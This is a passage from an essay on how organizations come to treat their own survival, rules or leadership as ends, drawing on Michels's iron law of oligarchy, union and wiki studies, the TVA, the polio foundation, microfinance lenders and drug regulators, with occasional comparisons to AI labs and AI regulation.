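The lead researcher, John Mendeloff, called the program's effects "real, but not very large", according to EHS Today's *Adequate Enforcement of Cal-OSHA’s I2P2 Can Reduce Injuries*. He thought the main reason was that inspectors often did not go beyond the employer's written document. Some may not have had time to do more. Firms therefore had more reason to keep the document in order than to worry about the training it described.

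Two voluntary schemes followed a similar pattern. Since 1994, Pennsylvania has given firms with a certified safety committee a 5 percent discount on workers' compensation insurance (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2010, *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*). An earlier working paper by the same researchers (2008) found that injury rates fell no more at participating firms than elsewhere, but fell further at participants that complied well than at those that complied poorly. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* also found only a weak and inconsistent link between enrolment and injuries. Firms that completed their action plans had up to 14 percent fewer lost-time injuries unrelated to COVID-19, though some of the drop may reflect changes in how they handled claims.

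Firms that carry out a program properly may also be better run in other ways, so some might have improved without it. But all three programs included activities as well as documents, and injuries fell most where there was evidence that firms had carried out the activities. A company that threw out everything its safety department produces could therefore lose work that prevents injuries.

Many safety practices lack evidence of this kind. Regulators in aviation, rail and nuclear power rely on safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad, 2020) found little or no research on whether these arguments lead to safer systems. This gap is also relevant when AI labs point to their safety frameworks.

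### What paperwork is good for

Rules and records also have benefits that injury counts don't measure. Merton acknowledged that they protect junior staff from a superior's whims, since both have to follow them, and let people who dislike each other cooperate. Strict rules also help people without influence, because an office that makes exceptions only for cases it reads about in the press treats people less equally than one that makes none. An exception for Balchen would have seemed fair, but a Norwegian deckhand who had spent the same months on an American freighter might have had as good a claim and no press coverage.

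Rules can also let people benefit from experience they don't have. Provan and Rae would keep the requirements to wear a harness five metres up, to test the air in a confined space where there is a risk of explosion, and to shore up a three-metre trench, because these requirements came from bitter experience. A supervisor who has never seen a trench collapse can follow the shoring rule on the first day. If a trench does collapse, a signed permit helps investigators find out who approved the work, provided the signer had looked at the trench.

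Proving safety to outsiders can be a legitimate aim in itself. Rae told the inspectors about roadside maintenance crews so hard to find that their own company has to phone the supervisor to locate them. An inspector who arrives with the supervisor won't see how the crew works when it is alone, so asking for records is understandable. Rae also warned that when regulators demand less, businesses tend to bring in private auditors, who in his view do a worse job.

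But producing proof takes time that people could spend on safety itself. Provan and Rae had seen supervisors go from spending the whole day with their teams to spending half of it on paperwork, much of it about safety. They suggested that inspectors could sometimes ask workers what the risks on a site are and accept a good answer as evidence that the company has dealt with them. Such an answer would be harder to prepare in a canteen the day before than a written assessment, but it would leave less of a record for a court or a later inspector. Insisting on a written assessment for that reason serves a purpose, but an inspector is treating the form as the goal if they need no record, have just heard the crew describe every hazard correctly, and still mark the site down for a missing form.

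## How leadership and organization become ends in parties and unions

Provan and colleagues followed safety professionals who had little say in how their companies worked. The German sociologist Robert Michels was more interested in leaders. In his 1911 book, known in English as *Political Parties*, he argued that a small group of leaders ends up ruling every organization, which he called the iron law of oligarchy. He also argued that under such leaders the organization's survival replaces its aims.

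Michels drew mainly on the German Social Democratic Party, the first socialist party to reach a million members. He had been an active member from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy*. The party wanted to make Germany democratic and said it ran itself democratically. Michels thought that if even this party had an oligarchy, other organizations were unlikely to avoid one.

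### From delegation to self-preservation

Michels's argument in *Oligarchy*, a selection from the book, starts with size. Ten thousand members cannot settle their business in one meeting, because they could not all get there at short notice and no speaker could make himself heard. So they have to delegate, and at first they control their delegates closely. Early leagues of Italian farm workers elected a chief only if he won four fifths of the vote, and he needed written authority signed by every member to negotiate with employers. The leagues also opened their accounts to everyone, partly so that any member could learn the bookkeeping and take over.

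Such arrangements break down as the work gets harder. Some early English unions chose delegates by lot, but drawing lots is a poor way to find someone who understands labour law and can speak in public. By Michels's time, unions were examining candidates for secretary on their legal knowledge and letter writing. The Social Democrats had opened a school for officials in Berlin in 1906. Of its 141 students, 52 already worked for the movement. Of the other 89, 49 (55 percent) found posts in it as soon as they finished, and 40 had to go back to manual work. Michels gives these figures for 1910–11, but the first three courses had only 31, 33 and 26 pupils, so 141 is probably the total since the school opened. Michels thought the school was unintentionally widening the gap between leaders and members.

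Trained officials are hard to replace because they know the budget and the rules of debate, which members with full-time jobs have little chance to learn. A leader who knows this can get his way by offering to resign. When a critic proposed changing the rules of the General Association of German Workers in 1864, its president, Ferdinand Lassalle, threatened to leave, and the association expelled the critic. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned because they disagreed with party members about a general strike, and voters re-elected 21 of them.

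Leaders can also absorb a rival movement. This is a form of cooptation, in which an organization secures its position by giving powerful outsiders or opponents a part in its decisions. When young German socialists began organizing on their own, the party and union leaders first disapproved and then set up a central committee to guide them. The young socialists got four of its twelve seats.

Finally, leaders come to depend on the party for their income. A metalworker who has edited a party newspaper for fifteen years cannot easily return to the lathe, and Tolbert and Hiatt, in *On Organizations and Oligarchies*, quote Michels's remark that for such leaders "loss of their positions would be a financial disaster". Such leaders therefore avoid anything that might lead the state to close the party down, even when the party's aims call for it. Michels concluded that the party "gradually becomes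 an end-in-itself". Drochon explains in *Robert Michels, the Iron Law of Oligarchy and Dynamic Democracy* that Michels later used this idea to explain why Europe's socialist parties failed to oppose the First World War. Drochon adds that Michels believed the leaders had the best intentions.

### Two claims in one law

Michels did not distinguish the claim that a few people will rule an organization from the claim that its aims will change to suit its rulers. Shaw and Hill (2014) test the two claims separately in *Laboratories of Oligarchy*.

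Rule by a few and a change of aim can each occur without the other. Suppose a union has had the same president for thirty years and nobody could remove her, but she bargains hard and wages keep rising, which is what the members joined for. A few people rule this union, but its aim is intact. Now suppose 8,000 members of another union vote by post to give up wage bargaining and run a holiday camp. That union has changed its aim openly enough to count as goal succession, but no small group imposed the change.

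Only the claim about aims describes anything like goal displacement. Many safety organizations are oligarchies by design. The staff of a drug regulator do not elect its head, and the founders of an AI company may hold most of the votes. The fact that a few people run such an organization doesn't show that they have stopped pursuing its purpose, though it does mean that few others could make them resume if they stopped.

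Michels also judged leaders by whether they served the members. A safety organization exists mostly for people outside it, so it could be fully democratic internally and still serve its staff at the public's expense.

### Whether a few people always end up in charge

Michels had good reason to think that large organizations must delegate. Tolbert and Hiatt describe research on worker-owned collectives that refused to delegate and made every key decision by consensus, but they doubt that many organizations could do this. Drochon cites one estimate that an organization of equals must stay under 1,000 members. Still, members can delegate the work and keep some of the decisions. For example, they can vote on a wage agreement without meeting in one hall. Michels knew that parties had tried referendums, but thought the referendums failed because members lacked the time and the competence.

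He was less convincing on the power of experts. Max Weber, his mentor, wrote to him in December 1910 that a shoemaker dominates his customer in one sense, because the customer cannot make boots, but the customer dominates the shoemaker in another. Similarly, party members who pay dues and vote have some hold over officials who know more than they do. How much they have probably depends on whether anyone else could do the officials' work. The collectives rotated jobs so that more people learned each one.

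The evidence that leaders are hard to remove is substantial but ambiguous. *Union Democracy Reexamined* (Levi, Olson and colleagues, 2008) cites a study by Edelstein and Warner, who found that incumbents rarely lost elections in American and British unions. Michels would have expected this, but it could also be because most union leaders were doing a decent job. Data on how often incumbents stayed in office after losing a strike or signing a bad contract would help distinguish these explanations.

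Leaders in the German party faced more open opposition than Michels's account suggests. Nettl (1965), in *The German Social Democratic Party 1890-1914 as a Political Model*, found that until a few years before the war, members could argue for nearly any opinion in the party's newspapers and at its meetings. Local secretaries cared more about giving members a lively evening than about imposing the party line. From about 1911 the party press began to censor the far left, and private papers show the executive increasingly manoeuvring behind the scenes to avoid public defeats. This supports Michels's prediction about the direction of change, though the party had been large for years before these changes occurred.

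The best-known exception to the law is the International Typographical Union, which represented American printers. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied it in *Union Democracy* (1956). Two lasting parties competed to run the union, its main offices changed hands fairly often, and members took a real interest in its politics. They argued that events in the union's history had made open opposition legitimate, and that several features then kept it so:

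- Members could call a referendum, so leaders did not fully control what came to a vote.
- They elected their leaders directly. A small body of representatives would have been easier for incumbents to win over.
- Officials earned little more than printers did, which gave them less reason to cling to office.
- Local branches had a good deal of independence.
- Printers were skilled and educated, and their odd working hours meant that they spent time together and talked about the union.

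Several of these features block a particular step in Michels's argument. For instance, losing office is no financial disaster for a president who can return to the printing shop for nearly the same pay. But Tolbert and Hiatt point out that nobody can separate the features' effects, because one union had all of them at once.

Levi and colleagues studied another union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, which represents dockworkers on the American West Coast, and judged it a lasting democracy. The dockworkers also had fairly equal pay, and they knew one another well because they met at a union-run hall that shared out the jobs. But they were not highly educated, and their union had no permanent opposition parties, so union democracy may not require either. The comparison is limited, though, because Levi and colleagues had a different idea of democracy, which put more weight on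 whether members took part, voted directly on contracts and could easily recall a leader.

Stratton re-examined the evidence in 1989 and found that the printers' union, once an exception, had also drifted towards oligarchy. Levi and colleagues think its democratic fervour faded before the industry disappeared, so the loss of printing jobs probably does not fully explain the drift. The dockworkers' union, by contrast, stayed democratic even after shipping containers transformed the work and cut its membership.

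Dimick argues in *Revitalizing Union Democracy* that oligarchy in American unions depends on American labour law. If he is right, some of the oligarchy that seems inherent in organizations results from statutes that a legislature could amend.

### Whether the aims change

Michels assumed that German workers wanted a revolution, so when their leaders settled for gradual reform, he thought they were abandoning their followers. Drochon reports evidence that the members themselves preferred reform. If so, an official who worked for shorter hours instead of an uprising was doing what the people who paid him wanted. The party's actions no longer matched its revolutionary programme, but that doesn't show that the leaders' salaries were the cause.

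Michels's own branch may have misled him. He was active in Marburg, a university town where small craftsmen dominated among the few members. Many members were printing workers who looked up to university-educated men, partly because such men wrote the books they printed. Weber had warned him that workers in the big cities were more defiant.

Weber also objected to the idea that power always makes people conservative, and gave the Jacobins of the French Revolution as a counterexample. The Bolsheviks became another a few years later. They had a small, disciplined leadership, as Michels would have predicted, but it used its position to make a revolution. Michels replied that Bolshevism was not a democratic movement. That may be true, but the Bolsheviks still contradict the claim that rule by a few leads to caution.

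Nettl explains differently why organization grew at the expense of the German party's original spirit. Under the imperial constitution, the government did not depend on elections. The Social Democrats won a third of the votes in 1912, which might have brought them into government in Britain but gave them no share of power in Germany. The party kept itself apart from the rest of society and built organizations to occupy its members. In Nettl's view, organization grew as moral fervour declined, and even became a substitute for it. Safety departments that add a form because they cannot add a worker to the night shift are in a similar position. On this account, organization becomes an end when people cannot act on their purpose, regardless of how much they value their jobs.

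Nettl's account also contains evidence about livelihoods that is awkward for Michels. Between 1898 and 1903, the party argued over whether to work within capitalism or hold to the doctrine that it would collapse. Lawyers with ordinary practices and journalists with national reputations tended to support working within it. Lawyers who lived by defending socialists in court and journalists who wrote only for the party press held to the doctrine. So the people who depended most on the party defended its original doctrine, whereas Michels would lead us to expect them to water it down. They may still have been protecting their jobs, since the doctrine kept the party isolated and an isolated party needed its own lawyers and newspapers. But trade union leaders, who were also paid officials, backed reform. We therefore can't predict which of an organization's aims people will give up just from knowing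 that they live off it.

Voss and Sherman (2000), in *Breaking the iron law of oligarchy*, studied the opposite change, asking how unions that had settled into a cautious routine could take up more radical aims again. By the 1990s, many American locals (branches of a national or international union) spent most of their effort on servicing, which meant negotiating contracts and handling complaints for existing members. Several parent unions wanted them to recruit new workers and act more like a social movement.

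*What it Takes for Unions to Enlarge Their Mission* (Voss, 2013) describes a study based on interviews with 29 organizers and officials and information on 14 locals in northern California. The locals belonged to three parent unions representing service, hotel and restaurant, and food workers. The researchers judged whether a local had changed by looking at how many staff worked on organizing, what training it gave members, and whether it used tactics such as public campaigns against companies.

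About a third of the locals had changed fully. Three conditions occurred together in them:

- A crisis had brought in new leaders, through an election or through intervention by the parent union.
- At least half the staff came from outside the membership, and almost all of these had experience in other social movements.
- The parent union supplied trained organizers and money.

In the locals that did not change, many staff avoided the new work because they feared losing power or even their jobs, much as Michels would have expected. Members resisted too. They were used to having somebody handle their complaints and were reluctant to join civil disobedience. A leader who followed the members' wishes might have gone on servicing contracts.

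In some cases, the parent union took over the local and installed new leaders. Concentrating power further up broke the tie between leadership and cautious aims, so these locals recovered a broader purpose without necessarily becoming more democratic. This counts against the claim that rule from above must narrow an organization's aims. However, Voss and Sherman chose parent unions that were already pushing for change, so the figure of a third can't be generalized to all unions. Fourteen locals are also too few to show whether two of the three conditions would have been enough.

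### A test on 683 wikis

Shaw and Hill looked for Michels's pattern in wikis, where it should have been easy to avoid. A wiki is a website that its readers write together, like Wikipedia. Its administrators are unpaid volunteers with extra powers, such as deleting pages and blocking users. A wiki can have any number of administrators, and adding one costs nothing.

They began with 76,473 wikis hosted by the company Wikia, on subjects from video games to the city of Seattle, and took the 1 percent with the most contributors. After removing those with faulty data they had 683. Their records covered every edit from 2004 to April 2010, and they compared each wiki with itself and the others week by week, allowing for its age and how busy it was. Three results would support Michels:

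- A wiki becomes less likely to appoint new administrators as it gains contributors.
- Administrators make more of the edits to the pages where a wiki sets its policies.
- They undo more of the work of experienced contributors, meaning people with at least five accepted edits and no more than a quarter of their edits undone.

The first two results would be evidence that a few people rule, and the last would be evidence that their interests have moved away from everyone else's. Shaw and Hill found all three. When the number of contributors doubled, the odds of appointing a new administrator in a given week fell by about 14 percent.

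The other two effects were much smaller. Shaw and Hill write that each 1 percent growth in contributors went with 3 percent more policy edits by administrators and 5 percent more undone edits, but their coefficients imply increases of roughly 2 and 3 percent when the number of contributors doubles. They acknowledge that these effects amount to fractions of an edit per week on a typical wiki, and that contributors might not experience them as a move into oligarchy.

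I would trust the evidence on who rules more than the evidence on aims.

Contributors kept arriving at Seattle's wiki until 2010, although nobody had become an administrator since late 2005. Over those years, its administrators undid experienced contributors' edits less often, so a few people stayed in charge with no sign of growing conflict. An administrator who undoes an edit disagrees with the contributor about an article, but may simply be correcting a mistake.

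In an earlier study of Wikipedia, Konieczny found many factors that prevent or slow the development of oligarchy. This is compatible with Shaw and Hill's finding, because they measured averages and noted that some of their wikis were more democratic than others. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), which compares Wikipedias in the Serbo-Croatian languages, cites Shaw and Hill as finding that most such projects become oligarchic. An average can't show that, because a strong trend in some wikis could produce the same average while many others hardly changed.

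### A law or a tendency

Michels's best-known sentence, "Who says organization, says oligarchy", is stronger in English than in German. Drochon notes that the German refers to a *tendency* to oligarchy, and that the political scientist Giovanni Sartori suggested calling it a bronze law. Michels thought that education and competition between parties could weaken oligarchy. But he dropped the point about competition from the 1925 edition, by which time he was moving towards fascism.

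Diefenbach's *Why Michels' 'iron law of oligarchy' is not an iron law* (2018) rejects the theory on theoretical and methodological grounds, and argues that democratic organizations have many ways to avoid oligarchy. Lassila, Kimppa and colleagues (2020), a Finnish reading group, summarize the article, which divides Michels's reasoning into six steps, from the division of labour to a closed caste of leaders, and disputes each one. The article also objects that no evidence could disprove the law, because a democratic organization might always become an oligarchy later.

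The objection about evidence is a good one, because even if the printers' union had stayed democratic for a hundred years, a believer in the law could still have told us to wait. To be testable, the law would need a time limit. Believers could predict, for example, that nine in ten unions with over 10,000 members will have no contested election for president within thirty years. That prediction would also specify how much oligarchy the theory implies.

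Lassila and colleagues were not sure that Diefenbach had refuted Michels, though they had not read Michels's book. They thought the article had turned an iron law into an iron threat. Showing that each step can fail refutes the claim that oligarchy is inevitable, but it doesn't show how often the steps succeed. A manager deciding how much to worry about oligarchy needs to know that more than whether an exception has ever occurred.

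Evidence from unions and wikis suggests that a stable minority tends to end up in charge as an organization grows, and large organizations that avoid this for decades seem to be uncommon. It is much less certain that an organization's aims also tend to change. Officials sometimes protect their posts at the expense of a wider purpose, as some of the Californian union staff did. But leaders have also followed members who wanted less than the official programme, defended an old doctrine that suited them, or pushed reluctant members towards more ambitious aims. An entrenched leadership is therefore a reason to check whether an organization still serves its purpose, but only weak evidence that it doesn't.

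Even this judgement rests on cases that researchers chose because they were striking. Michels picked a party whose democratic ideals made its oligarchy look scandalous. Lipset, Trow and Coleman picked a union because it seemed to break his law, and Levi and colleagues openly call the dockworkers' union a deviant case. Researchers are unlikely to write a book about a union whose officers have served quietly for twenty years and still do what members want. Suppose 30 unions in 1,000 had betrayed their aims, 5 had stayed unusually democratic, and researchers wrote a book about each of these 35. Betrayal would look six times as common as unusual democracy, and readers would learn nothing about the other 965 unions.

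Shaw and Hill avoided much of this problem by choosing wikis for their size, before they knew how any of them was governed. But wikis become large by attracting contributors, so their sample leaves out any that drove people away early, perhaps because a few administrators had taken over. A better estimate for unions would come from drawing a few hundred at random from an old register, recording each one's stated purpose, and tracing what happened to all of them, including those that closed.

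## How survival becomes the end in nonprofits and public agencies

Michels blamed cautious aims partly on leaders' need to keep their posts. But an organization may change its work to survive even when nobody in it has much to lose, because it depends on outsiders for money and support.

Suppose a town has ten homeless shelters, whose directors all believe that homeless people do best in flats of their own. The city pays a shelter €25 a night for each dormitory bed it fills and nothing for flats. Five directors fill dormitories to stay open, and plan to add flats when they can afford them. The other five spend all their money on flats and run out within three years. Only dormitories are left in the town, although no director has changed her mind. The city's payments lead some directors to compromise and also determine which shelters survive.

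Political allies can have similar influence. An agency that needs a vote in the legislature every year will hesitate to offend the people who can deliver it.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority and its allies

The US Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, control floods, sell cheap electricity and help a poor farming region recover. It soon had powerful enemies. Private electricity companies fought it in court, and TIME's *TVA's Triumph* describes how Tennessee's senator Kenneth McKellar tried to make it hand out jobs as political favours. The agency refused and hired on merit.

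The sociologist Philip Selznick studied the agency from the inside in 1942 and 1943 and found that it had been much more accommodating about farming (*TVA and the Grass Roots*, 1949). The agency's official doctrine was to work through the valley's existing institutions. For farming, these were the state land-grant colleges, which taught agriculture and had agents advising farmers in almost every county.

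One of the TVA's three directors, Harcourt Morgan, had been president of the University of Tennessee, a land-grant college, and the other two largely left farming to him. People from the colleges staffed the agency's agricultural department, and the county agents ran its program for testing new fertilizers on farms. Selznick called this arrangement informal cooptation, because the colleges gained real power that nobody had announced. In formal cooptation, outsiders get a visible role and some of the work, but the organization keeps the decisions. The TVA formally coopted the farmers' associations that handled its fertilizer. By 1949 they served 115 of the valley's 125 counties but had little say over policy.

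The agency gained a local constituency. The county agents were close to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby of mostly better-off farmers with influence in Congress, and this support made it harder to attack the TVA as a scheme from Washington. The colleges also saw benefits for themselves. Their own appraisal, which Ball wrote up in *Study of the work of the land-grant colleges in the Tennessee Valley*, covers the "mutual advantages" of working together.

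In exchange, the TVA gave up several of its policies. It had at first bought a broad strip of land around its new lakes to keep the shores public for conservation and recreation. The agricultural staff wanted that land in private farms, and the agency cut its purchases to little more than the lakes required. The fertilizer program mostly reached farmers who owned land and could afford to experiment, while tenants got little from it and the colleges for Black students had almost no part in it. The TVA also sided with the land-grant colleges against other federal agencies, including the Soil Conservation Service, which wanted to work with farmers directly.

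The alliance may still have been worthwhile. According to *TVA After 40 Years*, households in Tennessee paid more than five cents per kilowatt-hour in 1933, and by 1972 the TVA had brought the price down to a quarter of that. If the colleges' friends in Congress helped protect the dams, the alliance that kept tenant farmers from getting fertilizer may also have helped them get cheap electricity. The TVA also gave away control over land and farm policy to keep control over its dams and hiring. An agency that wanted as much power as possible for its own sake would have been more reluctant to give up the shoreline.

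Later writers have questioned whether fear for the agency's survival explains all this. Richard Colignon's *Power Plays* (1997), a reanalysis of the TVA's early history, puts more weight on conflicts within the New Deal, networks of policymakers and "ruthless domination". The directors did quarrel in public until President Roosevelt dismissed the chairman, Arthur Morgan, in 1938. Hargrove's *Prisoners of Myth* follows the agency's leaders and culture over six decades, including the troubles that began around 1970, long after the bargain with the colleges.

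The timing is also a problem for Selznick's explanation. Harcourt Morgan was on the board from the start, and he may have favoured private farms because he believed in them. In that case the agency dropped the shoreline policy because one faction won an argument, not because the agency wanted political protection. Board minutes would support Selznick if they showed the directors weighing land purchases against votes in Congress, and would count against him if they showed Morgan arguing that public land was simply bad for the valley.

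### The polio foundation after the vaccine

Unlike the TVA, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis ran out of work. Roosevelt founded it in 1938 to fight polio, and millions of people funded it with small gifts through a campaign called the March of Dimes. PBS reports that by 1954 the foundation was receiving nearly half of all donations to American health charities, although tuberculosis, cancer and heart disease were bigger threats.

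*Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) reconstructs what happened next from the foundation's archives. When Jonas Salk began developing a vaccine in 1951, the foundation's head, Basil O'Connor, compared himself to the head of General Motors with a car that was about to become obsolete. He asked a colleague, Melvin Glasser, to be "in charge of worrying". Glasser commissioned surveys of the public and of the foundation's volunteers, including a Columbia University study based on interviews with 234 local chapter leaders.

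David Sills, a Columbia researcher who probably drew on those interviews, published *The Volunteers* in 1957. As e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* explains, the foundation had to consider what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once their job is done. When the book appeared, O'Connor's organization had known since April 1955 that the vaccine worked, but it did not announce a new purpose until July 1958. In between, it had 3,100 chapters and tens of thousands of volunteers whose main task was nearly finished.

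The new program added arthritis, birth defects and other viral diseases to polio, but drew little public interest. Donations had peaked at more than $64 million in 1954 and fell for the next ten years. By 1959, chapters in half of the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million. The foundation gave up arthritis in 1964 to concentrate on birth defects, and in 1965 its annual campaign raised more than the previous year's for the first time in a decade.

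Much of this looks like self-preservation. Glasser drew up 28 criteria for a new program. One essential criterion was that the disease threaten people in every region and social class, because that suited a charity that collected small gifts from everybody. The planners knew that care of the elderly was a huge need, but rejected it partly because O'Connor thought it would not interest the chapters. When the Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation asked for a year's delay so the two organizations could talk, he went ahead anyway. In 1960 he stopped paying for the care of polio patients, which he had promised to continue, so the people the foundation existed to help lost support while it was building up programs for others. Tolbert and Hiatt observe that studies of such changes come very close to blaming leaders' interest in keeping the organization going, but rarely do so explicitly.

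There is also a good case for what O'Connor did. His foundation had just helped defeat a disease, and it had experts on viruses, a national network of volunteers and a proven way of raising money. He thought breaking it up would be "a criminal disservice to the American people". Birth defects badly needed attention, since many families kept affected children out of sight, and by late 1964 the foundation was supporting 51 centres that treated and studied them. The foundation did end patient aid, but its chapters could no longer pay for it, and O'Connor cleared their hospital debts by moving money from richer chapters to poorer ones.

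Birth defects were probably a good choice, but the planners had looked for a disease to fit their organization. That need not be a fault, since a surgeon whose hospital closes will look for another that needs surgeons, and patients are better off if she does. It is more worrying that Baghdady and Maddock describe elaborate research into which purpose to adopt and no comparable research into whether to close. O'Connor and his colleagues asked themselves whether they had to go out of business, but they surveyed the public and the volunteers about what else they would support.

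This was goal succession, and O'Connor announced it at a press conference broadcast nationally on radio and television. Donors who disliked the new purpose could stop giving, and many apparently did. A wish for control does not explain the change well. Headquarters did increase its control over the chapters in 1960, when it began taking a quarter of their net campaign income for research, but four years later it handed its arthritis program to the new Arthritis Foundation. That concession was incomplete, since the new foundation's president was William Clark, whom O'Connor had hired to direct medical care.

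### The Townsend clubs

Another American movement of the 1930s lost momentum but never openly replaced its purpose. In 1933 Francis Townsend, a California doctor, proposed that the government pay $200 a month to everyone over 60 who stopped working and spent the money within the month. Clubs campaigning for the plan soon had perhaps two million members. The plan seemed less urgent after the Social Security Act of 1935 provided smaller pensions, and even less urgent during the wartime and postwar boom.

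The sociologist Sheldon Messinger (1955) studied the Townsend organization as its movement declined. It kept calling for the pension but increasingly worked to keep its remaining members and raise money. Clubs held card parties, dances and picnics, and the organization sold vitamins under the Townsend name.

A card party can be a good means of campaigning if it brings in people who then write to their congressman. It has become an end when members don't mind that the pension goes unmentioned all evening. They may still have gained from the company, which matters a great deal to a widow of seventy-five. But if she was paying her dues to win a pension, she wasn't getting what she paid for, whereas a donor to the polio foundation after 1958 could at least find out where the money was going.

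By the 1950s the Townsend organization had little power left to defend. Few politicians had reason to fear it, and it had no authority over anyone outside its own clubs. It still had some income, a few jobs and a social life for its members, and these were enough to keep it going.

### Larger loans in microfinance

Researchers studied all these organizations because something dramatic had happened to them. Microfinance allows a broader test, since hundreds of lenders to the poor report the same kinds of figures every year.

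Many microfinance lenders began as charities and later became companies with shareholders. In most countries a charity cannot take deposits, and it has no shares to sell, so it relies on donors and subsidized loans. The head of Pakistan's largest microfinance program, who had to pay up to 18 percent to borrow from commercial banks, called deposit-taking "a need, not a choice". Frontier AI labs similarly say they need outside investors because donors will not give them enough capital.

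In *From NGOs to banks*, D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues (2016) followed 66 lenders that made this change, using data from 1993 to 2011. One measure was average loan size. Poorer people usually borrow less, so a rising average may mean a lender has moved to better-off clients. The average rose from $566 before the change to $1,368 after it, and it also rose relative to national income per head. Loans had been growing slowly beforehand, then jumped in the year of the change and the year after.

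Clients also benefited. The lenders' income from interest and fees fell from 39.5 to 33.6 percent of their loans, and the researchers attribute 3.9 percentage points of that drop to the change.

But a rise in the average loan doesn't necessarily mean that a lender dropped poor clients. Suppose a lender has 1,000 poor clients who each borrow $500. If it keeps them all and adds 500 shopkeepers who borrow $3,000 each, its average loan rises to $1,333. If it drops half of the poor clients and adds 250 shopkeepers, the average is also $1,333, but 500 people have lost their lender. Roy Mersland, one of the researchers, also told Stanford Social Innovation Review that better funding might let a lender offer its existing customers more suitable loans. Because the study had no comparison group of lenders that remained charities, some of the growth might have happened anyway.

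*Impact of the Increasing Adoption of a Commercial Approach on Microfinance Institutions* (Sherpa, Olarewaju and Egbe, 2026), a much larger study of 2,102 lenders in 114 countries from 2002 to 2016, provides weak support for the same conclusion. For-profit lenders had more borrowers and made larger loans, but their financial performance was no better. The estimated gap in loan size, 1.378 times a country's annual income per head, is hard to believe because the average loan in the sample was only 0.751 times income per head. The estimate is also significant only at the 10 percent level, and the simple correlation in the same data implies a gap of about 0.43 times income per head.

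In *Microfinance mission drift?*, Mersland and Strøm (2010) found no drift in the industry as a whole. Across 379 lenders in 74 countries, the average loan did not grow between 1998 and 2008, although income per head in developing countries nearly doubled. Lenders with higher profits or higher costs per client did make larger loans, and costs mattered more. A lender that wants to keep serving the poor may therefore achieve more by cutting costs than by refusing to make a profit.

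These results are compatible because only a small minority of lenders had turned from charities into companies. Those few could move towards richer clients without changing the industry's average much, particularly if new lenders were starting with small loans. The evidence for drift is strongest among lenders that took on shareholders. Doing so gave them owners who could overrule their managers and, in most cases, a banking regulator that could inspect their books. These lenders gave up control to get money, which fits Lévesque's account of AI companies better than the view that organizations cling to control.

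### When survival is worth having

Whether an organization's survival is good depends on what would happen to its money and people if it closed. Suppose a health charity raises $30 million a year, and if it closed, its donors would give $20 million of that to other health charities and keep the rest. Its survival is then worthwhile as long as it does at least two thirds as much good per dollar as the others would. If the donors would give the others only $5 million, it needs to do only one sixth as much. So a mediocre charity can be worth keeping if its donors would not give to anyone else.

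The polio foundation had been taking nearly half of all donations to health charities, so the value of keeping it open depends heavily on what its donors would otherwise have done with their money. If people who stopped giving to it after 1955 gave to cancer or heart disease charities instead, closing it might have saved more lives than its birth defects program did. If they simply kept the money, the program was almost entirely a gain. Historians could get some idea by checking whether the income of other health charities rose as the foundation's fell.

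An organization's overall benefits can hide a loss for the people it was meant to help. The TVA probably did the valley far more good than harm, but the tenants it neglected were among the poorest people there. Asking the tenants about the TVA's bargain would have been a better check than asking the Farm Bureau, which had gained from it.

Few organizations plan to give their work away, but the one Hudson (1978) describes in *Maintaining Goals in a Mutual-Benefit Association* ran each program on the principle that another organization should eventually take it over. This happened often enough that no group of staff could use a program to dominate the association. A board of lay members made the important decisions, with the professionals in a subordinate role. Supervisors often earned less than the professional staff, so staff had little financial reason to turn a program into a permanent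 department and run it.

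## Why safety regulators control too much or too little

A regulator can lose its leader, its budget or some of its powers when people blame it for a disaster. Its officials therefore have a reason to be too strict, even if they lack the devotion to rules that Merton described. Companies and politicians often press regulators to be more lenient, and a regulator that gives in may allow too much.

### The asymmetry of blame

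A drug regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by refusing or delaying a good one. Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA for about fifteen years, writes in *Drug Kingpin* (Issues in Science and Technology) that officials fear the first error more. Newspapers and congressional committees pursue whoever approved the harmful drug, and the mistake can end a career, while keeping a good drug from patients is usually "a nonevent".

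Suppose a new drug will save 100 people over the next year if it works as hoped, but will kill 100 if it has a hidden flaw. If all these deaths matter equally, the regulator should approve the drug whenever the chance of a flaw is below 50 percent. But suppose an official expects ten times as much blame for a death the drug causes as for a death it could have prevented. That official will approve the drug only if the chance of a flaw is below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. If the blame is *b* times as heavy, the cutoff is 1/(1 + *b*). The official in this example will hold back drugs with a 9 to 50 percent chance of a flaw, even though approving them would save lives on average.

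The FDA owes much of its power to deaths that people could see. Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* describes how more than 100 people died in 1937 from Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that contained the main ingredient in antifreeze. The secretary of agriculture distributed photographs of a six-year-old girl who had died after taking it for strep throat. The next year, Congress gave the FDA the power to keep new drugs off the market until it had checked their safety. If a girl had died because a good medicine came a year late, nobody could have used her photograph this way, because nobody would have known that the delay caused her death.

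But some victims of delay know who they are. AIDS and cancer patients have lobbied the FDA to release drugs sooner, and its officials worry about criticism for holding up promising cancer drugs. Drugs that interest Congress or national newspapers tend to get through review faster. The asymmetry should therefore be weaker for drugs that treat people who are already seriously ill than for vaccines, whose beneficiaries can't be identified even afterward. The people who would have benefited from an AI model that a regulator delays would probably be just as hard to identify.

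Bad approvals can also have invisible victims. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births, because it raised levels of a hormone. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* recounts that a later trial found no meaningful benefit and that the FDA withdrew its approval in 2023. A mother whose baby came early despite the drug couldn't have known it was useless. So officials have the most to fear from harm that people can trace to a decision, which usually comes from approving something dangerous.

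### What faster drug approval gained and cost

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. They put the harm at no more than 56,000 life-years, based on drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons.

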